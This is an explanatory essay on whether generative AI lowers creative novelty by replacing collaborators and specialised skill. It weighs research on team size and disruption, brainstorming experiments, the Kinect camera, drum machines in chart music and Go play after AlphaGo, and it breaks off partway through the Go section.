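# Does generative AI reduce creative novelty by removing the need for collaboration and specialised skill?

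## What is the claim, and what would have to be true?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or code on request, after learning the patterns in large collections of existing work. For example, someone types "a knight fighting a dragon, in watercolour" and an image generator returns a picture. A language model, which generates text, predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. After "once upon a" it will nearly always add "time". The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, interviewed in the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), dates the technology to about 2020, with the text system GPT-3 and the image system DALL-E.

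Suppose a writer has the text of a children's book and can't draw. Until recently she had to find an illustrator or spend years learning to draw. Now she can generate the pictures with AI. Some people think she loses something by this, because an illustrator would have argued with her about the text and drawn the characters in ways she had never imagined, and years of drawing would have changed what she wanted to draw. They worry that if millions of people skip collaboration and training, the culture as a whole will produce less that is new. Others reply that without AI there would have been no book.

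In its strongest form the worry is an argument in four steps:

1. Collaboration and specialised skill (ability in a narrow field that takes long practice to acquire) produced much of what was new.
2. Generative AI leads people to use less of both.
3. What AI supplies in their place is a recombination of existing material, with less novelty than the collaborator or the skill would have brought.
4. So people make less novel work than they would have made without AI.

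Any of these premises could be false while the others are true. The premise about the past fails if lone amateurs produced novel work about as often as teams and trained specialists did. It also fails if teams only looked inventive because inventive people tended to join them.

The question assumes that people now collaborate less and use less specialised skill because they use AI for tasks that a collaborator or specialist would otherwise have done (substitution). AI could instead make collaborators or specialists more valuable (complementarity). *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), a study with narrative writers and visual designers, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that AI could bridge gaps between writers' and designers' knowledge, speed up feedback through quick drafts, and ease some of the psychological strain of working together.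 But the study looked at what the tools could do in design sessions, not how often writers stop working with designers outside those sessions. Counts of co-authors, commissions and hours of practice, before and after people adopt AI, would be more direct evidence of substitution.

To test whether AI brings less novelty, a study has to give people the same task, have some work with AI and others with a partner or specialist, and measure how novel and how good the results are. If the AI-assisted work is as good and differs as much from earlier work, this step of the argument fails. For a writer who uses AI to make illustrations, the right comparison is with the illustrator they could actually have found and paid, who may not have been very original. Many users would not have worked with an illustrator at all.

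Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because it depends on whether "less novel" refers to the average work or the total amount of novel work. Suppose a hundred people write a book each and one book in ten is truly new, which gives ten new books. If AI raises the number of writers to a thousand and only one book in fifty is new, the average book is much less novel, but there are twenty new books. The conclusion could also be true for a reason the argument leaves out, because teams and specialists might carry on as before but all ask the same model for ideas.

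### Novelty, diversity and distance

Novelty is how much a work differs from what existed before it. The first detective story was very novel, and the latest country-house murder mystery probably isn't. A page of random letters is also novel, so creativity researchers require usefulness as well. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites the psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1983 work for this convention. A bridge design is useful if the bridge stands up, and a joke is useful if people laugh.

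Collective diversity is how much the works made by many people differ from one another. It is high when thirty pupils write about thirty different animals. Homogenisation is a fall in collective diversity, as when all thirty write about a golden retriever the next year. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement in this field to treating novelty and diversity as one measure, although a tool can raise the novelty of a single work and lower the diversity of the set.

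Recombination is making something by putting existing ideas or materials together in a new way, as when a film moves a samurai plot to the American West. The word describes a method, and the result may be startling or stale. The art scholar Teboho Lebakeng (2026) explains in *The medium is the mimicry* that an image generator synthesises a new picture from the statistical patterns it learned, rather than fetching or assembling existing pictures. AI therefore recombines patterns and styles, so it is inaccurate to say that it only cuts and pastes.

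To put numbers on any of this, researchers often use semantic distance, a computed measure of how different two texts are in meaning. A program turns each text into a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Real systems use hundreds of axes and usually compare angles, but two axes and a ruler are enough to show the idea. Take three story ideas:

- A lighthouse keeper finds a letter in a bottle. Put it at (1, 1).
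- A fisherman's net brings up a bottle with a letter inside. Put it at (2, 1).
- An accountant discovers that her best client died forty years ago. Put it at (5, 4).

The two bottle stories are 1 unit apart. The accountant is 5 units from the lighthouse keeper and about 4.2 from the fisherman. The average of the three gaps, about 3.4, is a simple measure of the trio's collective diversity.

Now suppose the writer of the accountant story asks a chatbot for help and switches to a story about a diver who finds a sealed letter in a wreck, at (1, 2). The average gap between the three stories drops to about 1.1, which is homogenisation. But if most earlier published stories were office mysteries bunched around (6, 4), the accountant story was 1 unit from that bunch and the diver story is about 5.4 units from it. By this measure, the writer's own story became far more novel, while the three stories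 together became far less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises experiments with AI-assisted writing that found much the same pattern, in which individual works improved but the pool of works narrowed.

Semantic distance measures what a text is about much better than how well the author carried out the idea, so a brilliant telling and a dull telling of the bottle story may get almost the same score. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so the page of random letters might score as very far from everything else.

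### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Whether "mere recombination" is a serious criticism depends on how else people can produce new ideas. The standard answer comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three ways of doing so.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and Shakespeare described sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden distinguishes combining ideas this way from shaking marbles in a bag, because there must be an intelligible path from one idea to the other.

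Exploratory creativity finds things nobody had noticed within a set of rules, such as those of the sonnet or organic chemistry. How much is left to find depends on the rules. Players have already made every possible move in noughts and crosses, but chess still has an astronomical number of possibilities.

Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were basically strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which made a whole new field of chemistry conceivable. Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before.

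The third step of the argument is a different claim under each heading. AI looks well suited to combination. In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program had anything like an ordinary adult's store of associations. Language models have since learned from more text than any person could read. The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls them "connection machines" in his 2024 article *Automating creativity*, and adds that most new ideas are combinations. So the critic has to show that AI's combinations are more predictable than people's, not just that they are combinations.

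The claim sounds much stronger if it is about transformation. In INSEAD Knowledge's *AI Won't Kill Creativity*, a report of a panel discussion, the music researcher Gérard Assayag argues that AI can't remap a field, because a system that learned from past data has no place in a particular social moment. His example is Marcel Duchamp exhibiting ordinary manufactured objects as art. In a similar thought experiment in his newsletter, the historian Dan Cohen argues that a language model built in 1966 from every book and article up to then would not have been curious about the length of the coast of Britain, the question with which Benoit Mandelbrot helped start the study of fractals. Both cases are imagined, and one clear instance of a model changing a field's rules would disprove Assayag's claim. Boden also thought that the vast majority of what original artists and scientists do is exploration,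 and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring, so an AI that never transformed anything could still add a great deal that is new.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A chatbot may delight a user with a suggestion it has already given to many others. The argument about AI concerns ideas that are new to history, and a user's sense of having become more creative is weak evidence about that.

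### Friction and democratisation

Most people who make this argument appeal to friction, which *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) defines as the experience of difficulty while pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. The paper argues that moderate friction helps people learn and find meaning, while too much overwhelms them. It answers the objection that washing machines save effort too by arguing that they remove drudgery, whereas a chatbot lets people go from having an idea to judging it without the thinking in between. It also contrasts friends, who disagree with us, with AI companions, which agree with nearly everything. The paper makes a good case about learning and friendship, but it doesn't measure whether friction makes work more novel, so anyone who wants to use it to support the four steps has to add that link.

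*Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024), an essay in *The New Yorker*, gives one reason generative AI might reduce novelty. It treats art as the result of a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story involves roughly ten thousand of them, and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred. The program must fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices other writers made, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Chiang thinks companies that promise art that is "all inspiration and no perspiration" misunderstand how art is made, because the small choices made along the way matter as much as the grand conception.

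Counting choices leaves room for art made with AI, since someone who revises for weeks makes many more choices than someone who types one prompt. Chiang accepts this. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images to arrive at twenty for an exhibition, and Chiang is willing to call a person with that much control an artist. But he doubts that companies want to sell tools that demand so much work. He also says that a work can be new without being unlike everything before it, because it comes out of one person's life. A computed distance between works wouldn't detect that kind of newness, so Chiang could be right about art even if every measurement found AI-assisted work to be novel.

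Lebakeng argues that artists' ideas take shape as they work with materials, as when a drip of paint or a crack in a glaze shows them a possibility they had not planned. He says the camera moved the difficulty of making an image from the hand to the eye, while a text prompt removes it from the body altogether. Aaron Hertzmann holds that the person using the tool remains the artist because she still judges, selects and refines. Lebakeng replies that this is taste, which can't replace what an artist discovers by struggling with a material. He offers no data on working artists, and he limits the claim to images that people make from text prompts alone. It is also not obvious why an odd accident in a generated picture couldn't give someone an idea just as a drip of paint does.

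The opposing claim is that AI democratises creative work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made it in a 2025 interview quoted in *Should AI Democratize Art?* by the philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2025). Altman said that "lowering the barriers to entry" increases the number of people who can contribute, and that everyone benefits. He conceded that it had "not been a complete win", according to Geo News' *Altman defends AI art after Ghibli outcry, terms it 'net win'* (2025). As Boyd spells out the argument, someone with a good idea for a work but no artistic ability can use AI to make it, and other people get to enjoy something that would not otherwise exist.

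Boyd still rejects the argument that AI lowers barriers to creative work. Giving every basketball hopeful prosthetics to jump higher would open the professional game to many more players, but few people would think that worth doing. He says AI replaces the person instead of lowering a barrier for them. This is persuasive as a point about achievement, but it matters less for novelty, because a picture made from a new idea adds something new to the world, whoever deserves the credit.

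Mollick's democratising case is that few people used to be able to come up with good ideas, and now anybody can get them from a machine. He therefore expects execution to set innovators apart. He also reports that AI's ideas resemble one another more than people's do, which weakens his case.

The two camps fundamentally disagree about whether an idea exists before the work of carrying it out. Mollick and Altman's claim requires that it does, so that an untrained person already has something of her own and the tool lets her express it. Chiang describes a stranger who offers a novelist a "great idea" in exchange for half the proceeds, and argues that the stranger mistakes the sentences for a nuisance when they are a fundamental part of the storytelling. If people bring distinct ideas to the model, what they make with it should differ about as much as they do, but if most of the idea forms in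 the execution, very different people who hand the execution to the same model should end up with rather similar work.

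## Did new work depend on teams and specialists before generative AI?

The argument that generative AI reduces novelty depends on the claim that collaboration and specialised skill used to produce much of what was new. Most of the large-scale evidence for this comes from science and invention, because scientists and inventors sign their work and cite what they built on. Novelists and illustrators rarely cite anything, so anyone who applies these results to a children's book has to assume that making one is similar enough to writing a research paper.

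Scientists came to work together more. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, where few people need a laboratory, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Scholars in the arts and humanities still wrote over 90% of their papers alone.

Team papers also drew more citations (mentions in later papers). In science and engineering, the average team paper received 1.7 times as many as the average solo paper in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s a solo author was more likely than a team to write the most cited papers, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times more likely than a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. So even on this evidence, the dependence on teams is fairly recent.

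Citations are an imperfect measure of novelty. Researchers also cite papers because they are useful, famous or convenient summaries, and a paper with more authors has more people to talk about it at conferences. If citations did measure novelty, this evidence would nearly settle the question for the last few decades.

### Unusual combinations

A more direct way to look for novelty is to examine which earlier works a paper cites together. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, did this for 17.9 million papers. For each pair of works in a paper's reference list, they counted how often papers published that year cited the same two journals together. They then shuffled the citations at random to estimate how often the pairing would occur by chance. A pair of journals got a positive score if it appeared more often than chance and a negative score if it appeared less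 often. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a routine pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one.

Every paper therefore has a list of scores. Uzzi et al. counted a paper as highly conventional if its median score was in the upper half for all papers, and as containing unusual combinations if its 10th-percentile score was negative. Papers that met both criteria were the most likely to become hits, meaning that they were in the top 5% for citations after eight years. The hit rate was 9.11% for these papers, 5.82% for highly conventional papers without unusual combinations, 5.33% for less conventional papers with unusual combinations, and 2.05% for papers with neither.

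Papers with three or more authors contained unusual combinations 49.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for pairs and 36.1% for solo authors. Their sources were just as conventional overall, so teams were more likely to include something unusual in an otherwise conventional paper, which is the mixture that did best. The advantage was moderate, since more than a third of solo papers also had unusual combinations.

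The link between teamwork and unusual ideas is also only a correlation. A biologist who wants to borrow a method from physics may look for a physicist because the idea already needs one, in which case the unusual idea led to the team. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, found that the advantage of larger teams stops growing at eight to ten authors and then reverses, until the biggest teams make surprising combinations less often than solo authors.

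The hit rates are also relevant to the complaint that AI "only" recombines. By this measure, the most successful science before AI was recombination too, mostly of familiar material.

### Do small teams break more new ground?

Wu and colleagues focused mainly on a different measure, the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced. The idea is that when a paper changes the direction of a field, later authors have less need for its sources, so they cite the paper and stop citing what came before it. When a paper refines existing work, later authors tend to cite both the paper and its sources.

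The index takes the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, subtracts the number that cite it together with at least one source, and divides the result by the number that cite the paper, its sources or both. If six later papers cite only the paper, one cites it along with a source, and three cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. Scores run from −1, for a paper that purely develops earlier work, to 1, for a paper that completely displaces it.

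A developing paper can still be important. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is the paper in which Wolfgang Ketterle's group made a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultra-cold state of matter, out of sodium atoms. Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for the work. Later authors almost always cite the paper alongside its predecessors, because it achieved something that others had already described as possible.

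Wu and colleagues found that disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten produced more highly cited papers but very few of the most disruptive ones. The version published in *Nature* in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products.

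Small teams also built on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice what they had done. Large teams built on recent successes, so they had a ready audience.

Some of the gap between small and large teams arises because different people do different kinds of research, so Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. This is much better evidence than a raw comparison, though a scientist may still save certain projects for big teams. They also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, so small size alone can't explain the effect. Perhaps teams without these grants were freer to change their minds because they had not promised anyone a result.

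If these findings are right, they are a problem for the argument that AI reduces novelty by removing the need for collaboration, because the work with the fewest collaborators was the most disruptive. But other researchers have disputed them for several years, mainly over reference lists.

The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite one of the same sources, which pushes the disruption index towards zero whether or not the ideas are new. Teams grew over the same decades. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) analysed 7.8 million articles, controlling for the growth in reference lists, and found a very small relationship between team size and disruption that turned positive at eight or more authors.

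Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the negative link survives such controls. They attributed the positive result to counting citations for only five years after publication, whereas small teams may need a decade or more to have their effect.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran both sides' methods, and every combination in between, on the same data. Of the resulting 320 statistical models, 69% showed a statistically significant advantage for small teams. They then dropped the models they considered badly designed, such as those that did not compare authors with themselves. Of the 60 that remained, 58 favoured small teams and none significantly favoured large ones.

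But the effect was small. Going from two authors to seven lowered the disruption score by about 5% of a standard deviation, while the gap between a middling author and one in the top tenth for disruption was about 30% of one. So who the scientist was mattered around six times as much as this change in team size.

A difference this small can accompany a figure like 72% partly because most disruption scores bunch tightly around zero. A slight change in score can move a paper past many others, so differences look large when researchers rank papers and small when they compare the scores themselves.

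The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Huang and Xie (2026) argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the original finding was mostly an artefact. Using 47 million papers, they first reproduced the advantage of small teams. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors, the relationship reversed.

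Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one of its sources at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The new index is also better at identifying prize-winning work. It scores a Nobel-winning paper above a randomly chosen ordinary paper about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

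*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) responded within weeks, and its criticism of the new index is convincing. Suppose 100 later papers cite a discovery, and one of the discovery's sources has only 30 citations. Even if all 30 come from papers that also cite the discovery, the score against that source is (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.4. A little-known source can't produce a negative score, and most reference lists contain many little-known sources, so the average is almost always positive. Ketterle's sodium paper scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classed as developing, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

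The same arithmetic suggests that highly cited papers will usually score well on the new index. That would help explain both the index's success with Nobel papers and the higher scores of large teams, whose papers get more citations.

The reply defends the original claim less well. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin, Yang and Wu found that papers by several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the 5% that most strongly develop earlier work. This supports the half of the claim that large teams develop earlier work, but it doesn't show that they disrupt less, since large teams could be common at both extremes. The two sides also disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer.

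It is also unclear whether the index measures new ideas at all. In *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, Leibel, Tekles and colleagues compared disruption scores with researchers' own views of which of their papers were groundbreaking, and the two did not correspond. Researchers may misjudge their own work, but the paper also cites an earlier analysis of 335 articles honoured in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" announcements, which found that 77% answered a known question in line with existing theory. In Boden's terms, most celebrated science is exploratory rather than transformational, so an index that looks for work that displaces its predecessors would miss most of it.

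For the argument about AI, the safest reading is that the number of authors has little to do with how disruptive a paper is, in either direction. Author counts also miss some collaboration, since a scientist who publishes alone may have argued the idea through with colleagues for years.

### Why people have fewer ideas when they talk

In all of these studies scientists chose whom to work with, so none can fully separate the effect of collaborating from the effect of the kind of person or project that attracts collaborators. Psychologists can avoid this problem by assigning people at random to work together or alone. Most of their experiments concern brainstorming, which the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised. He told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, the wilder the better, to build on each other's ideas, and not to criticise. He claimed that the average person could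 think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. To make the comparison fair, they pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone and counted any repeated idea once. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups produced. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) reviewed 22 experiments of this type in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

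Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why groups that talk produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working apart. One possibility was that people coast when their ideas are pooled. To test this, they asked 48 German high-school pupils how to improve relations between Germans and immigrant workers. They told some pupils that each person's output would be compared with someone else's, and others that only the combined total counted. Pupils who expected a personal comparison produced more ideas, about 32 instead of 24 in talking groups and 84 instead of 65 in sets of four working apart. But the gap between talking and working apart was far bigger than coasting could explain.

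In this experiment, the ideas were also rated about equally original on average whether the pupils talked or not. Pupils working apart had many more ideas, so they also had more good ones. When each person expected to be compared, four pupils working apart had about 13 good ideas, against 3 for four who talked.

Another possibility was fear of judgement. Diehl and Stroebe told some students who were brainstorming alone that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas. Asked how to improve life in the suburbs, these students averaged 31 ideas, compared with 63 for students with no judges. But when the experimenters added a similar threat to both group and solo sessions, the gap between group and solo results did not shrink significantly.

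The remaining explanation was that only one person in a group can speak at a time. To test this, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when someone else was talking. Some had to stay silent until the lights went out, as they would in a conversation, and others could ignore the lights.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
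|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing one another | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but speaking at any time | 102.67 |
| Working alone | 106.00 |

There were only three groups of four students in each condition, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern is clear. People who had to wait their turn produced about half as many ideas as those who didn't, or fewer. Lack of time doesn't explain the loss, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Distraction by other people's ideas doesn't explain it either, because the loss was much the same when they heard nothing. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so they don't come up with new ones while waiting to speak.

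Later work broadly agrees. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that talking groups produced fewer and lower-quality ideas, especially when the groups were large. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reviews three decades of research that identified taking turns as a major cause.

These experiments are the best causal evidence in the area, and they count against having people talk while they come up with ideas. They don't count against having several people work on a problem, because the people who "worked apart" were still four people with different thoughts, and their pooled list was longer than any one of them could have written.

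These brainstorming experiments also provide little evidence about the collaboration that critics of AI want to protect. The participants were students with similar backgrounds who spent 15 minutes listing suggestions and never had to make anything. Osborn's rules ban criticism, such as an illustrator telling a writer that her second chapter doesn't work. People who defend friction in collaboration value that sort of disagreement, so experiments that ban it can't show that it is useless.

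### The burden of knowledge

Scientists might team up because none of them knows enough alone. The economist Benjamin Jones, who also co-wrote the study of unusual combinations, set out this theory in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Inventors usually have to learn what others have worked out before they can add to it, so each generation has more to learn as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower area, in which case they need partners who know the rest of what an invention requires.

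Suppose a field takes ten years to master, and then its knowledge doubles. A newcomer can study for twenty years, or learn half of it in ten and work with someone who has learned the other half. In the second case, it takes two people to do what one could do before.

Jones tested the theory on records of US inventors. Over time, inventors made their first inventions later in life, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams. Those in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge were also more specialised and more likely to work in teams, as the theory predicts. These are trends and comparisons between fields, so other causes, such as cheaper communication, could contribute. But the theory explains several trends at once, including the growth of teams in mathematics, where the price of equipment can't be the reason.

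Jones's theory supports the argument about AI less than it might appear to. In his account, people must specialise narrowly and work in teams to reach the frontier of knowledge, and narrower expertise leaves each person less able to innovate alone. He gives no reason to think that narrowness makes ideas newer. His theory therefore implies that innovation would benefit if a tool reliably supplied the knowledge that a partner would have brought. Critics of AI must also claim that a specialist contributes something besides knowledge that could be looked up.

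In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (2015), Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili studied patents on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cages and tubes of carbon atoms. They used software to sort the patents into topics by finding words that tend to occur together, then picked out the patents that had started a new topic. These were more likely to come from searching within a narrow area of knowledge, which is evidence against the view that new ideas come from joining distant fields. Patents that drew on a wider range of knowledge tended to have more economic value.

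This finding conflicts less with the results on unusual combinations than it seems to, because a "hit" there was a paper with many citations, which is closer to value than to newness. Someone who knows an area very well may be the only person able to notice that something in it doesn't make sense. But the study covers one technology and is correlational, so inventors who had already happened on something strange may have studied the area more deeply because of it.

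*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili, 2019) came closer to isolating a cause. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West. When the Soviet Union collapsed, their results suddenly reached other countries, and some areas of mathematics gained far more than others. Western mathematicians had not chosen this change, so it works rather like an experiment in speeding up a field. Generalists did better in slow-moving fields because they could bring in ideas from elsewhere. Specialists gained the advantage in fields that the new results sped up, because they understood the subject well enough to use those results. Other mathematicians also became keener to collaborate with specialists in the fast-moving areas.

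Deep skill seems to contribute more than just facts to new work, at least in fast-moving technical fields. This is the best-supported part of the claim that new work depended on teams and specialists. Teams are moderately more likely to make unusual combinations, but the evidence for this is only correlational. The number of authors makes almost no difference to how disruptive the work is, and people are less productive when they talk while thinking up ideas.

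Almost everyone in the records of published science and patents had serious training, though, including the solo authors. Wu and colleagues' lone disruptive scientists had years of practice in a field and a good idea of what others had tried. We can use these records to study trained people working alone, but they contain hardly any cases of people working alone without training, which is the situation of the writer who can't draw.

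## What happened when earlier tools replaced skills or partners?

Earlier tools that did the skilled part of a job give more direct evidence about people who skip training or partners. A games camera did the work of motion-sensing specialists, electronic instruments let one person make a record without a band, and Go programs became better than any human player. In each case, researchers have measured how varied the later work was.

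### A games camera in the laboratory

In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 add-on for the Xbox 360 console that let people control games by moving their bodies. Within days, a Spanish student had released code that let other devices read Kinect's data. Before Kinect, a laboratory tracking movement in three dimensions by computer needed either ordinary cameras and complicated software to work out depth, or a depth camera that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and still required specialist programming. Kinect automated enough of this work that a novice could use its output.

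The Kinect hack took researchers by surprise, so it is reasonable to attribute sudden changes in how they worked to it. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that teams then needed motion-sensing specialists less. Generalists brought in specialists from other areas instead, and the resulting research combined a broader range of knowledge.

Generalists also took up Kinect more readily. Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, compared researchers of similar ability whose past work differed in variety. Those with more varied records were three times as likely to use Kinect, according to Teodoridis (2021), in *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation*. Archaeologists, for example, used it to build three-dimensional models of historical sites that people could explore on a screen.

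In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) measured how individual researchers changed, using papers in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014, four years on either side of the launch. They compared each affected researcher with others who had previously published about as much, with about as many co-authors, on a similar range of topics. Software sorted the papers into about 50 topics by their wording.

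| Change after Kinect, relative to similar researchers | New to motion sensing | Already working on motion sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +65% | +9% |
| Different topics per year | +43% | +5% |
| New co-authors per year | +59% | +5% |
| New journals and conferences per year | +57% | +8% |

One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, went on to detect seizures in infants by combining audio and video.

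The newcomers' figures are probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis counted people as newcomers if they published on motion sensing only after Kinect's launch, so everyone in the group had branched out, and some may have been about to do so anyway. Their output on other subjects also rose by 36%, but researchers who were already branching out would publish more of everything. The figures for existing specialists don't have this problem, because those researchers were chosen for what they had published before the launch. Their gains were small, but Kinect doesn't seem to have narrowed their work, even though it automated much of their expertise.

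The newcomers also found many more new co-authors, so a tool can replace specialists without reducing collaboration. This fits Jones's burden of knowledge theory, in which people need partners mainly for their partners' knowledge.

All these figures measure the range of each person's work, though, not how much researchers differ from one another. If thousands of people from different fields start using the same camera, each may cover more topics while their papers become more alike.

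### Drum machines and chart music

Drum machines and synthesisers let one musician produce the sound of a whole band. Samplers, which record short sounds and play them back, let musicians reuse other people's performances. If replacing partners with machines makes work less varied, chart music from the 1980s onwards is a good place to look for the effect.

*The evolution of popular music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) analysed 30-second clips of 17,094 songs, 86% of those that reached the US Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. The researchers' software described each song's chords and its timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes a piano from a guitar playing the same note. It then sorted these descriptions into eight kinds of harmony and eight kinds of timbre, such as "piano, orchestra, harmonic".

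They measured each year's variety in four ways, and two of the measures changed a lot. One was the effective number of kinds in use, which would be eight if a year's hits used all eight kinds of timbre equally, and close to one if nearly all used the same kind. The other was how widely the year's songs were spread around the average song.

By both measures, variety fell to a low around 1986, then rose to its highest level in the early 2000s. Scientific American's *Pop Music Gets Its Fossil Record Analyzed* describes 1986 as the year when chart-topping songs sounded most alike.

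The narrowing was in timbre, not harmony. One increasingly dominant sound was "drums, aggressive, percussive", which Mauch and colleagues connect with the spread of drum machines and of gated reverb, the drum effect in Phil Collins's "In the Air Tonight". The other was "guitar, loud, energetic", the sound of stadium rock groups such as Mötley Crüe. Those groups had drummers and guitarists, so machines that replaced musicians can't explain all of the narrowing.

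Variety recovered because rap and related genres, which had been very rare in the charts before the mid-1980s, grew at the expense of rock. Mauch and colleagues found that the charts changed fastest around 1964, 1983 and 1991, and that the change around 1991, when rap took off, was the largest. Hip-hop producers relied heavily on drum machines and samplers, and often built tracks from fragments of old records. Hip-hop recombined existing music more openly than any other genre, and it also did the most to make the charts varied again.

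A fall in variety soon after a tool arrives may reflect the first popular way of using it, and people may find others. In 1986, measurements of chart music would have made a decent case that machines were making it uniform, but that case would have looked much weaker five years later.

This study can't show that the machines caused either the fall or the recovery, because Mauch and colleagues did not test causes and had no record of which songs used a drum machine or how many people made each song. They also looked only at hits. Rap had existed in the South Bronx since the 1970s, so American music was already more varied than its charts, and part of the recovery was a change in what people bought and what radio stations played.

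### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Professionals have studied its openings for centuries. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and in February 2017 players got the first strong program they could use themselves. They now use such programs for much of what they once did with teachers and rivals, like reviewing a game to find mistakes.

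Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, within the first 60 moves of a game. They scored each move by using the program KataGo to find the best move in the same position and comparing the two moves' chances of winning. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 100 minus the three-point difference, or 97. Scores barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

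They scored a game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that departed from every earlier game in the database. If some earlier game began with the same nine moves but none continued with the tenth, the score is 60 − 10 = 50. It usually gets harder to score well over time, because there are more past games to differ from. But scores jumped after 2016, so players were departing from past games at earlier moves.

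New moves also became better. Before the programs, they scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, even though other moves had improved by about 0.60.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had memorised the programs' moves. They excluded moves that matched KataGo's choice, and both quality and novelty still rose. They also added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, dated just before 2016, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. Professionals may have seen far more games played by programs than these while practising, so the test could have missed some copying, but copying is unlikely to explain the whole result.

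Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined whether professionals also began to play more alike. In nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021, they looked at corner patterns, the standard eight-move sequences with which players open the fighting in a corner of the board. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up between 8% and 13% of those played, but after 2017 the top four's share rose to 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen patterns were the same, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. The pattern that became most popular had almost never appeared before 2017, but soon accounted for 18.7% of patterns played.

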